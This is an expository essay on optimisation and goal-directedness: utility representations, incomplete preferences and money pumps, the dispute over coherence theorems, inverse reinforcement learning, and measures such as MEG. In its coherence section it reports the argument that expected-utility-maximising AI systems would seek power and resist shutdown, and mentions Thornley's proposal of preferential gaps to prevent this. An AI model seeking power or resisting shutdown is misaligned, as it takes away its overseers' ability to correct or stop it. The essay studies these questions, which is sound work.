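Her behaviour can also be described as maximising her expected price after waiting costs. Suppose one offer arrives each week, equally likely to be anywhere from £200,000 to £400,000, and each week of waiting costs her £25,000. Then £300,000 is exactly the right threshold. If she has an offer of £300,000, the next offer has an even chance of being higher, by £50,000 on average, so the expected gain from waiting another week is £25,000, the same as the cost. Someone who watched the sale could not tell whether she had calculated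 this threshold or just picked a round number.

Satisficing saves more effort when there are several criteria. Say Mara is looking for a flat and scores each one for quiet and for light. If she takes the first flat that scores at least 2 on both, she never has to decide how much light an extra point of quiet is worth. The drawback is that she may take a flat that scores (3, 2.5) when a (3, 3) flat was also available. Some general definitions of an optimising system, including one by the researcher Alex Flint, require only a target.

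### Improving step by step

The research note *Order-theoretic optimization* attempts to define optimisation as generally as possible, as movement up an ordering of states over time, so a ball rolling downhill qualifies. The note assumes that the ordering ranks any two different states. But if a system only ever moves from its present state to a better one, a "better than" relation without cycles is enough, even if it leaves some pairs of states unranked.

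With finitely many states, such a system must eventually stop. It can never return to a state it has left, because that would complete a cycle, so it ends in a state from which it can reach nothing better. One can also number the states so that every improvement raises the number. Take three flats, A = (3, 3), A⁻ = (3, 2.5) and B = (2, 4), and let "better" mean at least as good on both scores and higher on one. A is better than A⁻, and neither of them is better or worse than B. The numbering A⁻ = 1, B = 2, A = 3 fits, but so does A⁻ = 1, A = 2, B = 3. Both numberings rank A against B, even though the relation leaves them unranked.

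A chooser with cyclic preferences can improve at every step and still end up where it started. In the lottery paradox that Butler and Pogrebna used, the first of three tickets usually pays more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first. Suppose a man will pay 10p to swap a ticket for one that usually pays more. He starts with the second ticket, swaps it for the first, swaps the first for the third, and swaps the third for the second. Every swap was an improvement by his standard, but he now has his original ticket and 30p less. Economists call such a series of trades a money pump. Biologists know of similar cycles among competing traits.

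### Measuring optimisation

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to measure how much optimising a system has done. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one it achieved, and divide by the number of possible outcomes. Then

optimisation power = log₂(1 / share of outcomes at least as good).

The result is in bits, and each extra bit means the target was half as large. A one-in-a-million outcome scores 19.9 bits.

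The measure requires only an ordering of outcomes, not utilities. Of Mara's four possible Saturdays, the lake is the best, so it scores log₂(4/1) = 2 bits. Three outcomes are at least as good as the museum (the lake, the cinema and the museum itself), so the museum scores log₂(4/3), or about 0.4 bits. Home scores 0. Both utility functions in Mara's table give the same scores because they put the outcomes in the same order. An ordering with only two classes also works. If one outcome in a thousand counts as a success, any success scores about 10 bits.

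One reason to use utilities where they exist, given in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), is that achieving the second-best of three outcomes ought to count for more if it is nearly as good as the best than if it is nearly as bad as the worst. However, the zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so the measure shouldn't depend on them. One attempted solution measures each utility from the worst outcome, then calculates the share of the average utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. But adding an impossible outcome can change the score, which it shouldn't. For three equally likely outcomes with utilities 10, 9 and 0, the share for the second-best is 19/19, which gives a score of 0 bits. Adding an outcome with utility −1,000 and no chance of happening lowers the share to 2,019/3,019 and raises the score to 0.58 bits.

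Yudkowsky's version has a similar weakness, since it needs a way to weigh the possible outcomes. One can count them equally or weight each by how probable it would have been without the system. A commenter on the 2023 post imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. They are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores vastly more bits. This is a fair objection to the name "optimisation power", but not to the measure, which describes results rather than effort or skill.

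A high score is also weaker evidence of an optimiser than it looks. Luck produces a 10-bit result only once in 1,024 tries, but a commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that such a result is evidence against an optimiser being present if any optimiser in the area would have reached at least 100 bits. The ordering also can't be chosen to fit the result, because any sequence of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits on an ordering that puts that sequence first. Yudkowsky answers that calling something an optimiser is justified only if doing so shortens the total description of what happens, including the description of the optimiser's goal.

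The definition gives odd results when some outcomes are not comparable. Suppose each flat scores 1, 2, 3 or 4 for quiet and the same for light, giving 16 possible flats. Four of these are at least as good as A = (3, 3) on both scores, counting A itself, so A gets log₂(16/4) = 2 bits. Only three are at least as good as B = (2, 4), so B gets 2.4 bits. Counting every flat that is not worse would be just as reasonable. Eight flats are not worse than A and nine are not worse than B, which gives A 1 bit and B 0.8. The two counts therefore put A and B in opposite orders, even though the flats are not comparable on Mara's criteria.

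Both counts are still useful as bounds, because A will score between 1 and 2 bits however Mara settles the open comparisons. The gap between the bounds widens as more pairs go unranked. If no two of the 16 flats were comparable, the first count would give every flat the maximum of 4 bits and the second would give every flat zero, so the bounds would not narrow down any flat's score.

### Preferences with gaps

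If Mara prefers neither A nor B, she may be indifferent between them or she may have incomplete preferences. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, distinguishes the two by making one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album probably still can't choose if the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this second kind of missing preference a preferential gap. Mara has one, because A is better than A⁻ and she ranks neither against B.

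No single utility function can represent this pattern. As with the cups of coffee, a function that gave two options equal numbers whenever Mara has no preference between them would also give A and A⁻ equal numbers, even though she prefers A.

Gaps in people's preferences are hard to see in their choices, because people usually have to pick something. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2025) gives each option an upper and a lower utility, so that some pairs of options are not comparable. It shows that even data on a whole population's choices can sometimes rule out that everyone has complete preferences, and applies the method to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022) proposes ways to measure how incomplete a person's preferences are.

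Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that people may be unable to say which of two options they prefer. They thought utility would then have many dimensions, but did not develop the idea. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann kept a single utility function, but with weaker requirements. If the agent prefers one lottery to another, the function must give the preferred lottery a higher expected value. If the agent is indifferent between them, their expected values must be equal. If the agent doesn't rank them, either can have the higher expected value, or the two can be equal.

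For Mara, the sum of the two scores is such a function, with A = 6, A⁻ = 5.5 and B = 6. If she maximises it, she will never take a flat when a better one is available. But nobody could recover her preferences from the sum, because it makes A and B look tied and B look better than A⁻.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, solved this problem with a set of utility functions. If U is the set, and E_p(u) is the average of the function u under the lottery p, then

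p ≽ q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U.

If some functions favour p and others favour q, the agent ranks neither above the other. Mara's set contains her quiet score and her light score, if averages of these scores are meaningful to her. The set can rank an option against a gamble even when it can't rank that option against either of the gamble's outcomes. For example, A is not comparable with a quiet, dark flat that scores (4, 1) or a noisy, bright one that scores (1, 4), but it is better than a coin toss between them, which averages (2.5, 2.5).

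According to their theorem, transitive preferences over lotteries have such a representation if and only if they satisfy independence and a slightly strengthened form of continuity. The set of prizes must be compact, as the set of sums of money from £0 to £1 million is. If the preferences are also complete, one function is enough, and the theorem becomes the ordinary expected utility theorem. Leonetti (2025) answered a question that Dubra and colleagues had left open by showing that the analogous result can fail in a more general setting if there are uncountably many prizes.

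Different sets of functions can represent the same preferences. Mara could add the sum of her scores to U without changing her preferences, because if one option scores at least as high as another on both, the sum of its scores is at least as high too. The 2002 preprint of the paper proves that two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same functions by adding, positive rescaling, shifting by a constant and taking limits.

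A set of utility functions rules out A⁻ when A is available, but it lets Mara take either A or B. If her choice must respond to every small improvement in either flat, she needs a rate for trading quiet against light. Fixing that rate for every comparison turns the set into a single utility function, which gives her a global ordering.

### Trading into a loss

According to a standard argument, gaps are dangerous. Mara has been offered flat A, and the letting agent says she can switch to B. She doesn't prefer A to B, so she may accept. The agent then says she can switch from B to A⁻. She doesn't prefer B to A⁻ either, so she may accept again and end up with A⁻, which is as quiet as A but darker. Thornley traces this example to the philosopher Ruth Chang, and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson discusses it further in his 2022 book on money pumps.

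Unlike the man with the tickets, Mara had preferences that allowed each switch but did not require it, so she could have kept B. For such cases, Thornley proposes a rule of never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down. Mara turned down A when she took B, so the rule forbids A⁻. She ends with B, which is not worse than A.

An agent that follows the rule never has to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent gives up A and then has to choose between X and Y, and the rule forbids X because X is worse than A. Choosing Y goes against the agent's preferences only if Y is worse than X. But then, by transitivity, Y is also worse than A. Both later options are therefore worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would have kept A.

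The rule can fail when options change unexpectedly. After Mara switches to B, the landlord might withdraw it and leave her only A⁻ and an even darker flat, (3, 2). Both are worse than A, so the rule forbids both. She should take A⁻, and she would be worse off than with A because she had poor information, not because her preferences have gaps.

The rule also makes her choices depend on the past. She may switch from B to A⁻ if she began with B and has never been offered A, but not if she gave up A to get B. An observer who recorded only her options and choices would find this inconsistent.

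### Must an agent that avoids losses maximise expected utility?

Many writers on AI safety have argued that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility because they will avoid losses like these. In Thornley's reconstruction, the argument has three steps:

1. Theorems show that any agent that can't be represented as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in no way.
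2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore such agents can be represented as expected-utility maximisers.

Much depends on the conclusion, because people often add that such agents would seek power and resist attempts to shut them down.

Thornley's objection is to the first step. He went through the theorems that people cite and found none that supports it.

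| Theorem | What it shows | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility | Does not mention losses |
| Dutch book arguments | Bets can guarantee an agent a loss if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability | Does not restrict preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Does not mention losses or preferences |
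| Complete class | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities | Assumes complete and transitive preferences |

One could try to repair the first step by showing that an agent loses out if it violates any of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Gustafsson's book gives a money pump for each axiom, but the pump for completeness is the one that failed to force Mara into a loss. He notes that his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so if the completeness argument fails, the other three don't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences.

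Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that there is at least one simple theorem of this kind. It concerns an agent that has a price for switching from any state of the world to any other, positive if it would pay to switch, and that never pays a positive total over a series of switches that ends where it began. If this agent would pay to go from A to B and from B to C, then it would demand money to go from C back to A, because otherwise the three switches would be a money pump. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but pointed out that it only rules out cycles. Shah acknowledged that it assumes completeness, since it gives the agent a price for every switch.

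By the end of the exchange, Shah and Thornley agreed on most of the facts. Shah accepted that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, and said that people had already made the substantive criticism. But he thought the definition odd, because every theorem has assumptions and an informal summary can't list them all. This part of the dispute is mostly about words. Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) later presented a theorem for a setting in which each action fully determines the next state and the agent's values concern the state at a final time. The assumptions such results make about the agent's preferences matter more than whether the results count as coherence theorems.

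The second step is also open to doubt. A money pump works only if someone offers the trades, and Shah mentions that there may be nobody to do it. He thinks coherence theorems can't establish a risk from AI without a separate argument that AI systems will have goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, had argued against him that the pressure to avoid losses pushes systems towards having goals. Both could be right, since a system can be pushed towards having goals without ending up with them.

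### Committees with vetoes

Mara could also avoid the loss by refusing every trade that isn't a clear improvement. A committee does this if every member has a veto. Suppose one member cares only about quiet and the other only about light. The first vetoes a switch from A to B, and the second vetoes a switch from B to A, so the committee keeps whichever it has. No series of trades can make either member worse off. For any transitive "better than" relation on finitely many outcomes, there is a committee of this kind that accepts a trade exactly when it is an improvement, though it may need more than two members.

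In his 2019 post *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth proposed such committees as an alternative to the single utility maximiser. His example was financial markets, which seem to offer no sure profits but whose behaviour depends on their history. He argued that a market of utility maximisers need not have a utility function of its own, and that any system with gaps in its preferences that nobody can exploit can be seen as a market or committee.

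Wentworth later changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that vetoes avoid losses but also miss gains. Suppose Mara's committee has A⁻ and can reach A only by switching to B first. The member who cares about quiet vetoes the switch to B, so the committee keeps A⁻, although A is better. In the paper's example, two friends, David and John, share a pizza, and each vetoes any change of topping he dislikes. Three of the toppings are enough to show the problem.

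| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract, made before any offers arrive, in which John and David each give up one of these vetoes with some probability. They choose the probabilities so that anchovy is as common as before. Overall, this replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni.

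In a simplified case, the friends have mushroom on 60% of evenings and are offered anchovy. On the other 40%, they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. With vetoes, nothing changes, and average utility is 1.8 for David and 1.6 for John. Under the contract, David always accepts the pepperoni, and John accepts the anchovy two-thirds of the time. They now have mushroom on 20% of evenings, anchovy on 40% and pepperoni on 40%. David's average rises to 2.2 and John's to 2.0.

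The contract also gives the pair a single utility function, which counts David's utility once and John's twice. On this scale, mushroom and anchovy are worth 5 each and pepperoni is worth 8. No other way of responding to these offers has a higher average than the contract. More generally, if a group can randomise among its plans, any plan that can't be improved for one member without hurting another maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities.

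From examples like this, Wentworth and Lorell conclude that gaps like Mara's are unstable, because a system with such gaps can do better by its own standards by committing to more complete preferences. If a system has no gaps like these, any other gaps can be treated as ties, and it already behaves like a utility maximiser.

They present this as a sketch and list several weaknesses. The members ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract, and they must agree about which offers are likely. The value of a topping may also change with time, for example if someone nearby is about to swap sausage for mushroom. Bargaining could also break down, because many different contracts would improve on the vetoes. If John always accepted the anchovy, David would gain 0.8 and John 0.2, which is better for both than no contract. The original preferences don't determine how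 to divide the gains, so they don't determine which utility function the pair ends up with.

The argument was a problem for Thornley's proposal to give AI systems deliberate gaps in their preferences so that they would not resist being shut down. In defence of the proposal, *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) develops a more general version of the rule about refused options. At each point, the agent picks any acceptable plan that no other acceptable plan beat earlier on. Petersen proves that such an agent avoids sure losses and doesn't pass up sure gains, even under uncertainty. If Mara has A⁻ and knows that she can reach A only through B, the rule excludes keeping A⁻, because going on to A would be better. She will therefore switch to B, and may then stop there or go on to A, without having to rank A against B.

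A reader of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule completes the agent's preferences at the start, when the agent picks a plan. Petersen had compared the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but this doesn't mean it preferred hay to water.

After the agent has picked a plan, a single utility function may predict everything it does, and for some purposes that is enough. But if the agent faced the same situation many times, it might pick different plans, and slightly improving one of them might not change how often it picked the others. A utility maximiser that had been indifferent between the plans would always pick the improved one.

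## If any behaviour maximises something, what gives the description content?

If utility may depend on the whole history of what a system does, then every system, including those that nobody thinks have goals, has a utility function that predicts everything it does. The existence of such a function is therefore not strong evidence that a system is optimising.

Suppose a toy robot raises its left or right arm once a second for ten seconds, and a random number generator picks the arm. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories. Let h* be the one that occurs, and define

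U(h) = 1 if h = h*, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

No history has a utility above 1, and the robot achieved 1, so it maximised U. The proof uses no facts about the robot, so it works equally well for a river or a brick.

A similar function fits a policy, which is a rule that specifies an action for every history the system might have had so far, including those that never occur. Given a policy π without randomness, let U(h) be 1 if every action in the history h is the one π specifies, and 0 otherwise. A system that follows π always gets 1, while a system that would depart from π in some situation gets 0 whenever that situation arises. So π has the highest possible expected utility, and any policy that differs from it in a situation that could arise does worse.

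Even the man who pays 30p to swap lottery tickets in a circle maximises a utility function on histories. No utility function on tickets and money fits his trades, but one on histories can assign its highest value to the history in which he goes round the circle and ends up poorer.

These functions are useless for prediction because we can write them down only after seeing what the system does. Before the robot starts, the claim that it will maximise some function of its history is compatible with all 1,024 sequences. The test in Afriat's theorem has more content because utility must depend only on the quantities in each bundle, so the buyer who bought more of whichever good was more expensive could fail it.

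### Rewards that fit every policy

People who try to infer a system's goal from its behaviour face a related problem. They usually model the system as acting in a Markov decision process, which is also the standard model for reinforcement learning (training by reward). At each step, a system in state s takes an action a, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. An optimal policy maximises the expected sum of rewards, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward from the policy.

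In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. If rewards depend only on the state, and a₁ is the action that the policy takes in each state, the condition is

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

R lists the reward in each state, I is the identity matrix, and P₁ and Pₐ contain the probabilities of moving between states under actions a₁ and a. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward a system can expect from there if it keeps to the policy. The condition therefore requires a₁ to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those action a leads to. If the reward is the same in every state, all states are equally valuable, so the condition holds whatever a₁ is and every policy is optimal.

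In a university lecture on inverse reinforcement learning, Mario Martin describes excluding answers such as constant rewards by choosing the reward that makes the best action beat the second best by as much as possible. This rule comes from the researcher, not the system. Engineers have similar freedom when they look for a cost function that fits a controller.

Better data can replace some of these assumptions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Their solution applies to agents that choose with some randomness but choose better actions more often. It requires observing such an agent under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. Randomness helps because it reveals the sizes of preferences as well as their order. Someone who always takes tea over coffee may prefer it slightly or greatly,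 but if she takes it 80% of the time, that frequency gives some indication of how much she prefers it.

### What coherence leaves open

In 2018 Rohin Shah used the trivial utility function to criticise the argument that advanced AI systems will have goals because they will avoid making losing trades. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his argument as follows. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. The research group AI Impacts reaches the same conclusion in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*

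Shah's example, which Grace repeats, is a creature that only twitches. A powerful system that maximised the number of its future twitches might guard its power supply. Motors wired to a random number generator will not, although the trivial utility function fits their behaviour perfectly. Knowing that some utility function fits a system therefore gives no reason to expect it to protect itself or acquire resources.

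A money pump is evidence of a mistake only if we assume the agent cares about where it ends up. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* contrasts preferences over future states of the world with preferences over whole histories. If the man with the tickets cares only about which ticket and how much money he ends up with, paying for trades that return him to his original ticket leaves him worse off by his own standard. If he cares about histories, he may have wanted to make those trades.

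People who expect AI systems to have goals reply that training will make this assumption true. Developers grade systems on results, and a system that liked going round in circles would score poorly. This is a good reason to expect goals, but it depends on how systems are trained and does not follow from coherence alone.

### Limiting what utility may depend on

The most direct way to give the description content is to limit what utility can depend on. Consider a delivery robot that starts each trip in the hall or the lobby and goes to either the kitchen or the office, which are equally far away. From the hall it always goes to the kitchen, and from the lobby it always goes to the office. If utility depends only on where the robot ends up, its trips from the lobby rule out a preference for the kitchen, and its trips from the hall rule out a preference for the office. Only indifference fits,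 and it would fit any other behaviour too. Observation can therefore refute the claim that the robot prefers one room to the other.

The description loses this content if utility may also depend on the action taken in each starting room. A reward of 1 for the robot's usual choice and 0 for the other makes its behaviour the only optimal policy. The same construction works for any policy that assigns one action to each state.

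Limits on the utility function also exclude some purposes that people have. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied three kinds of task: a set of acceptable behaviours, a partial ordering of behaviours, and a partial ordering of trajectories (the sequences of events that behaviour produces). They proved that each kind includes tasks that cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, meaning a reward that does not depend on anything before the current step. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or establish that none exists.

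"Always go in the same direction", an example from *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), is a task of the first kind. A robot on a circular track of four squares may go clockwise or anticlockwise for ever, but it must not turn back. If both policies are optimal from every square, then the two moves must be equally good on every square. It is then also optimal to go clockwise from square 1 and anticlockwise from square 2, which makes the robot shuttle between them for ever. So no reward on squares and moves can make both steady directions optimal without making turning back optimal too.

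*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* proves that a set of policies is exactly the optimal set for some Markov reward if and only if it consists of all the policies that keep to some list of permitted actions for each state. Given such lists, a reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for the rest makes exactly those policies optimal. No Markov reward can therefore make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability uniquely optimal, because if that mixture is optimal, always playing rock is optimal too.

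If the state includes the robot's last direction, the reward can favour repeating it, which solves the problem of the circular track. But each addition to the state lets utility depend on more of the past, and once the state includes the whole history, the trivial function is available again. How much a claim about utility rules out therefore depends on what the state leaves out.

### The intentional stance

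Another approach is to ask whether talk of goals helps anyone predict what a system will do. It comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting behaviour. Taking the physical stance means applying the laws of physics to the system's physical make-up. Taking the design stance means assuming that the system will work as designed, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing how it works. Taking the intentional stance means treating the system as an agent with beliefs and desires and asking what such an agent would rationally do. This lets someone who has never seen a chess program's code predict that it will take an undefended queen.

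Dennett holds that the success of such predictions justifies talk of beliefs and desires. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, argues that the intentional stance is increasingly useful for AI agents. If an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Levine thinks that with calculators and compilers, the goal belongs only to the human operator.

On this view, the trivial utility function is harmless, because "the brick wants to stay where it is" predicts nothing beyond "the brick stays where it is". But to use the idea as a test, we need a way to measure how much attributing a goal adds to our predictions.

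### Simple goals

Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed such a test in *Agents and Devices* (2018). *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a comparison of two hypotheses about an observed system. The "agent" hypothesis is that the system usually takes the best action for some goal and sometimes acts at random, and the "device" hypothesis is that it just turns inputs into outputs. The test gives simpler utility functions a higher prior probability and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent.

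Suppose that a robot on a floor of 100 squares always takes the shortest route to its charger. A table with one of four directions for each square takes 200 bits. If a general route planner takes 60 bits and the charger's location another 7, the agent description takes 67. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, the agent description starts out 2¹³³ times as probable as the table, and watching the robot doesn't change the ratio, since both predict the same movements. The arm-raising robot's trivial utility function, however, has to contain the whole list of arm movements, so an agent description that uses it is longer than the list alone.

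The test depends on what counts as a device. If any program counts, then "run this planner with this charger" is also a device, and takes about 67 bits. The comparison can favour agents only if programs that plan don't count as devices.

Simplicity helps even less in finding out which goal a system has. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that it can't separate an agent's goals from its errors in planning. They treated behaviour as the joint product of a reward and a planner, a rule that turns rewards into actions. An observer sees only the behaviour. For example, at least three explanations fit a father who loses every chess game against his daughter.

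| What he values | How he plans |
|---|---|
| Losing | He picks the best move for what he values |
| Winning | He picks the worst move for what he values |
| Nothing | He plays these moves whatever he values |

All three explanations predict the same moves. Reversing both the reward and the planner turns the first into the second and adds only a few bits. The third requires only a description of his play, which can't be much longer than any explanation that generates the play, because that explanation can itself serve as the description. So all three are close to the shortest possible explanation. The true explanation may be that he wants to win but overlooks knights and gets tired after an hour. It contains more detail than one needs to predict his moves, so a preference for simplicity counts against it.

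Levine similarly argues that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world. One such assumption is that mistakes are random, as in Orseau's agent hypothesis. This is reasonable for a robot with a noisy motor, but it would imply that a smoker who has been trying to quit for years doesn't really want to quit.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, replaced description length with sampling. One of their procedures picks a policy at random. Another picks a reward at random and then a policy that is close to optimal for it. The goal-directedness of a policy is the ratio

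G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy).

Suppose the delivery robot has ten possible starting rooms, which gives 1,024 policies for choosing between the kitchen and the office. If rewards depend only on the destination, half of all random rewards are higher for the kitchen. Always going to the kitchen therefore scores (1/2)/(1/1,024) = 512. Going to the kitchen from nine rooms and the office from the tenth scores 0 if the second procedure picks only optimal policies.

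These probabilities are hard to calculate in larger problems, so Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of policy apart, using 10,000 small random decision problems, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether the policy took actions that left the state unchanged. Policies with high scores did this less often and tended to visit states from which they could reach more other states.

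They also fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on maths problems, scoring its predictions on either one random token (a word or part of a word) per text or every token. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity could identify which scoring method had been used, even for models fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems. The training method therefore leaves a trace inside the model, but the connection to goals is much weaker, because scoring a model on fewer tokens doesn't obviously give it more of a goal.

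### Goals that improve predictions

MacDermott and colleagues measured how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does. To calculate their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), one proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the decisions to explain and a utility function U to test.
2. For every average utility that the system could achieve, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. These policies represent agents that pursue U with different levels of skill and have no other habits.
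3. Find the one that best predicts the system's actual behaviour, and subtract the score of a uniformly random guess.

In symbols,

MEG(π) = max over m of E_π[ Σ (log m(d | o) − log(1/n)) ],

where m ranges over the policies from step 2. The sum runs over the system's decisions, d is the action it takes, o is what it observes beforehand, and n is the number of available actions. E_π is the average over the system's actual behaviour.

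In their example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right, equally often. It can smell which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. U is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. For a single decision, the policies in step 2 choose each action with probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β represents skill. The probability of going towards the cheese is therefore e^β/(e^β + e^(−β)), which is 0.8 when β = ln 2. The average log probability that this policy assigns to the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the MEG is 0.19. The same calculation gives the other values in the table.

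| Trips towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because neither result looks like an accident, and mention that systems that do worse than chance could be given a negative score. The father who always loses at chess would also score highly, but the score alone would not be enough to tell whether he was trying to lose.

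Because step 3 chooses the best level of skill, the unit of utility doesn't affect MEG. If β were fixed at 1 instead, a mouse that always got the cheese would look more goal-directed when the cheese counted as 2 than when it counted as 1. MEG is zero for any utility that the system can't affect. Its maximum increases with the number of decisions, since a longer task can provide more evidence.

If a system's goal is unknown, one can search a class of utility functions for the one on which the system scores highest. But that function may describe a means to the goal rather than the goal itself. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can influence its target only through some intermediate variable, it scores at least as high for that variable as for the target. For example, a mouse that can get cheese only by pressing a lever will score at least as high for pressing the lever as for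 getting the cheese.

The researchers tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. When they replaced between 10% and 90% of an optimal policy's actions with random ones, MEG fell towards zero as the share increased. This happened whether they measured MEG against the actual reward or against the best-fitting utility function that a small neural network could find.

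A second experiment enlarged the target from one square to four. MEG for the actual reward fell, because more policies now did well and success was therefore weaker evidence of a goal. MEG for the best-fitting utility function stayed high. The optimal policy headed for the nearest target squares, so it looked as if it were pursuing a narrower goal than the one it was optimal for.

A system's MEG score depends heavily on which variables the utility function may include. If these include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the same reason that the trivial utility function fits any behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. However, leaving variables out risks missing a goal that nobody thought to test for. MEG also gives zero to a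 rock-paper-scissors player who picks each move with equal probability, even if this is a deliberate strategy against a clever opponent.

Calculating MEG requires the ability to run different policies in the environment and may be impractical for large systems. The score also applies only to the conditions under which the system runs. In Levine's example, a thermostat is rewired from a heater to an air conditioner. It then responds to cold by calling for more cooling, so a goal that used to predict its behaviour well now fails.

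### Can behaviour settle the question?

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, doubt that behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. They treat a system as a black box with inputs and outputs, and pair it with an environment that includes a condition for success. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher probability of succeeding at least once. They prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some such environment if and only if it is deterministic, meaning it never acts at random.

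One half of the proof resembles the argument for the trivial function. For any deterministic policy, we can construct an environment that stops at a random moment and returns success if every output so far matches the policy. Following the policy guarantees success, and any other behaviour risks failure. The other half uses the rock-paper-scissors argument that if a random mixture of actions is optimal, each action in the mixture is also optimal on its own. A policy can therefore be the only optimal policy for some goal exactly when it is deterministic.

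Random behaviour can be the unique optimum for a goal, but only relative to an assumption about what the system cannot do. Suppose a driver must take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether she has already passed one. If she always turns off, she takes the first exit, and if she never turns off, she misses both. If she turns off with probability q at each exit, she succeeds with probability q(1 − q), which is highest when q is one half, so her only optimal policy is to toss a fair coin at each exit. McGregor and colleagues use a related puzzle to make this point.

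They conclude that the intentional stance is optional and that a system usually has many interpretations as an agent. This is a strong objection if any goal is allowed. It is weaker against Orseau's test or MEG, because an environment designed to reward one particular policy is no simpler than the policy and doesn't help predict it. But these tests depend on a choice of description language or variables, and we can't tell from the system's behaviour which choice is right.

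*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that this makes objective measurement impossible. In one of its examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. If the model records only whether the mouse ends up in the black hole, all policies have the same utility and the MEG is zero. If it also records which side the mouse fell in from, a mouse that always goes left gets the maximum score. Nothing about the mouse has changed, so the paper is right that the score here depends on the observer's model.

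The paper also discusses how one could tell whether a mouse wants cheese in general, this particular piece of cheese or just to stop being hungry. In CliffWorld, the measure favoured a narrower goal than the real one. Experimenters can rule out some alternatives by changing the environment, for example by removing the nearest target squares, but they will always leave some finer distinctions untested.

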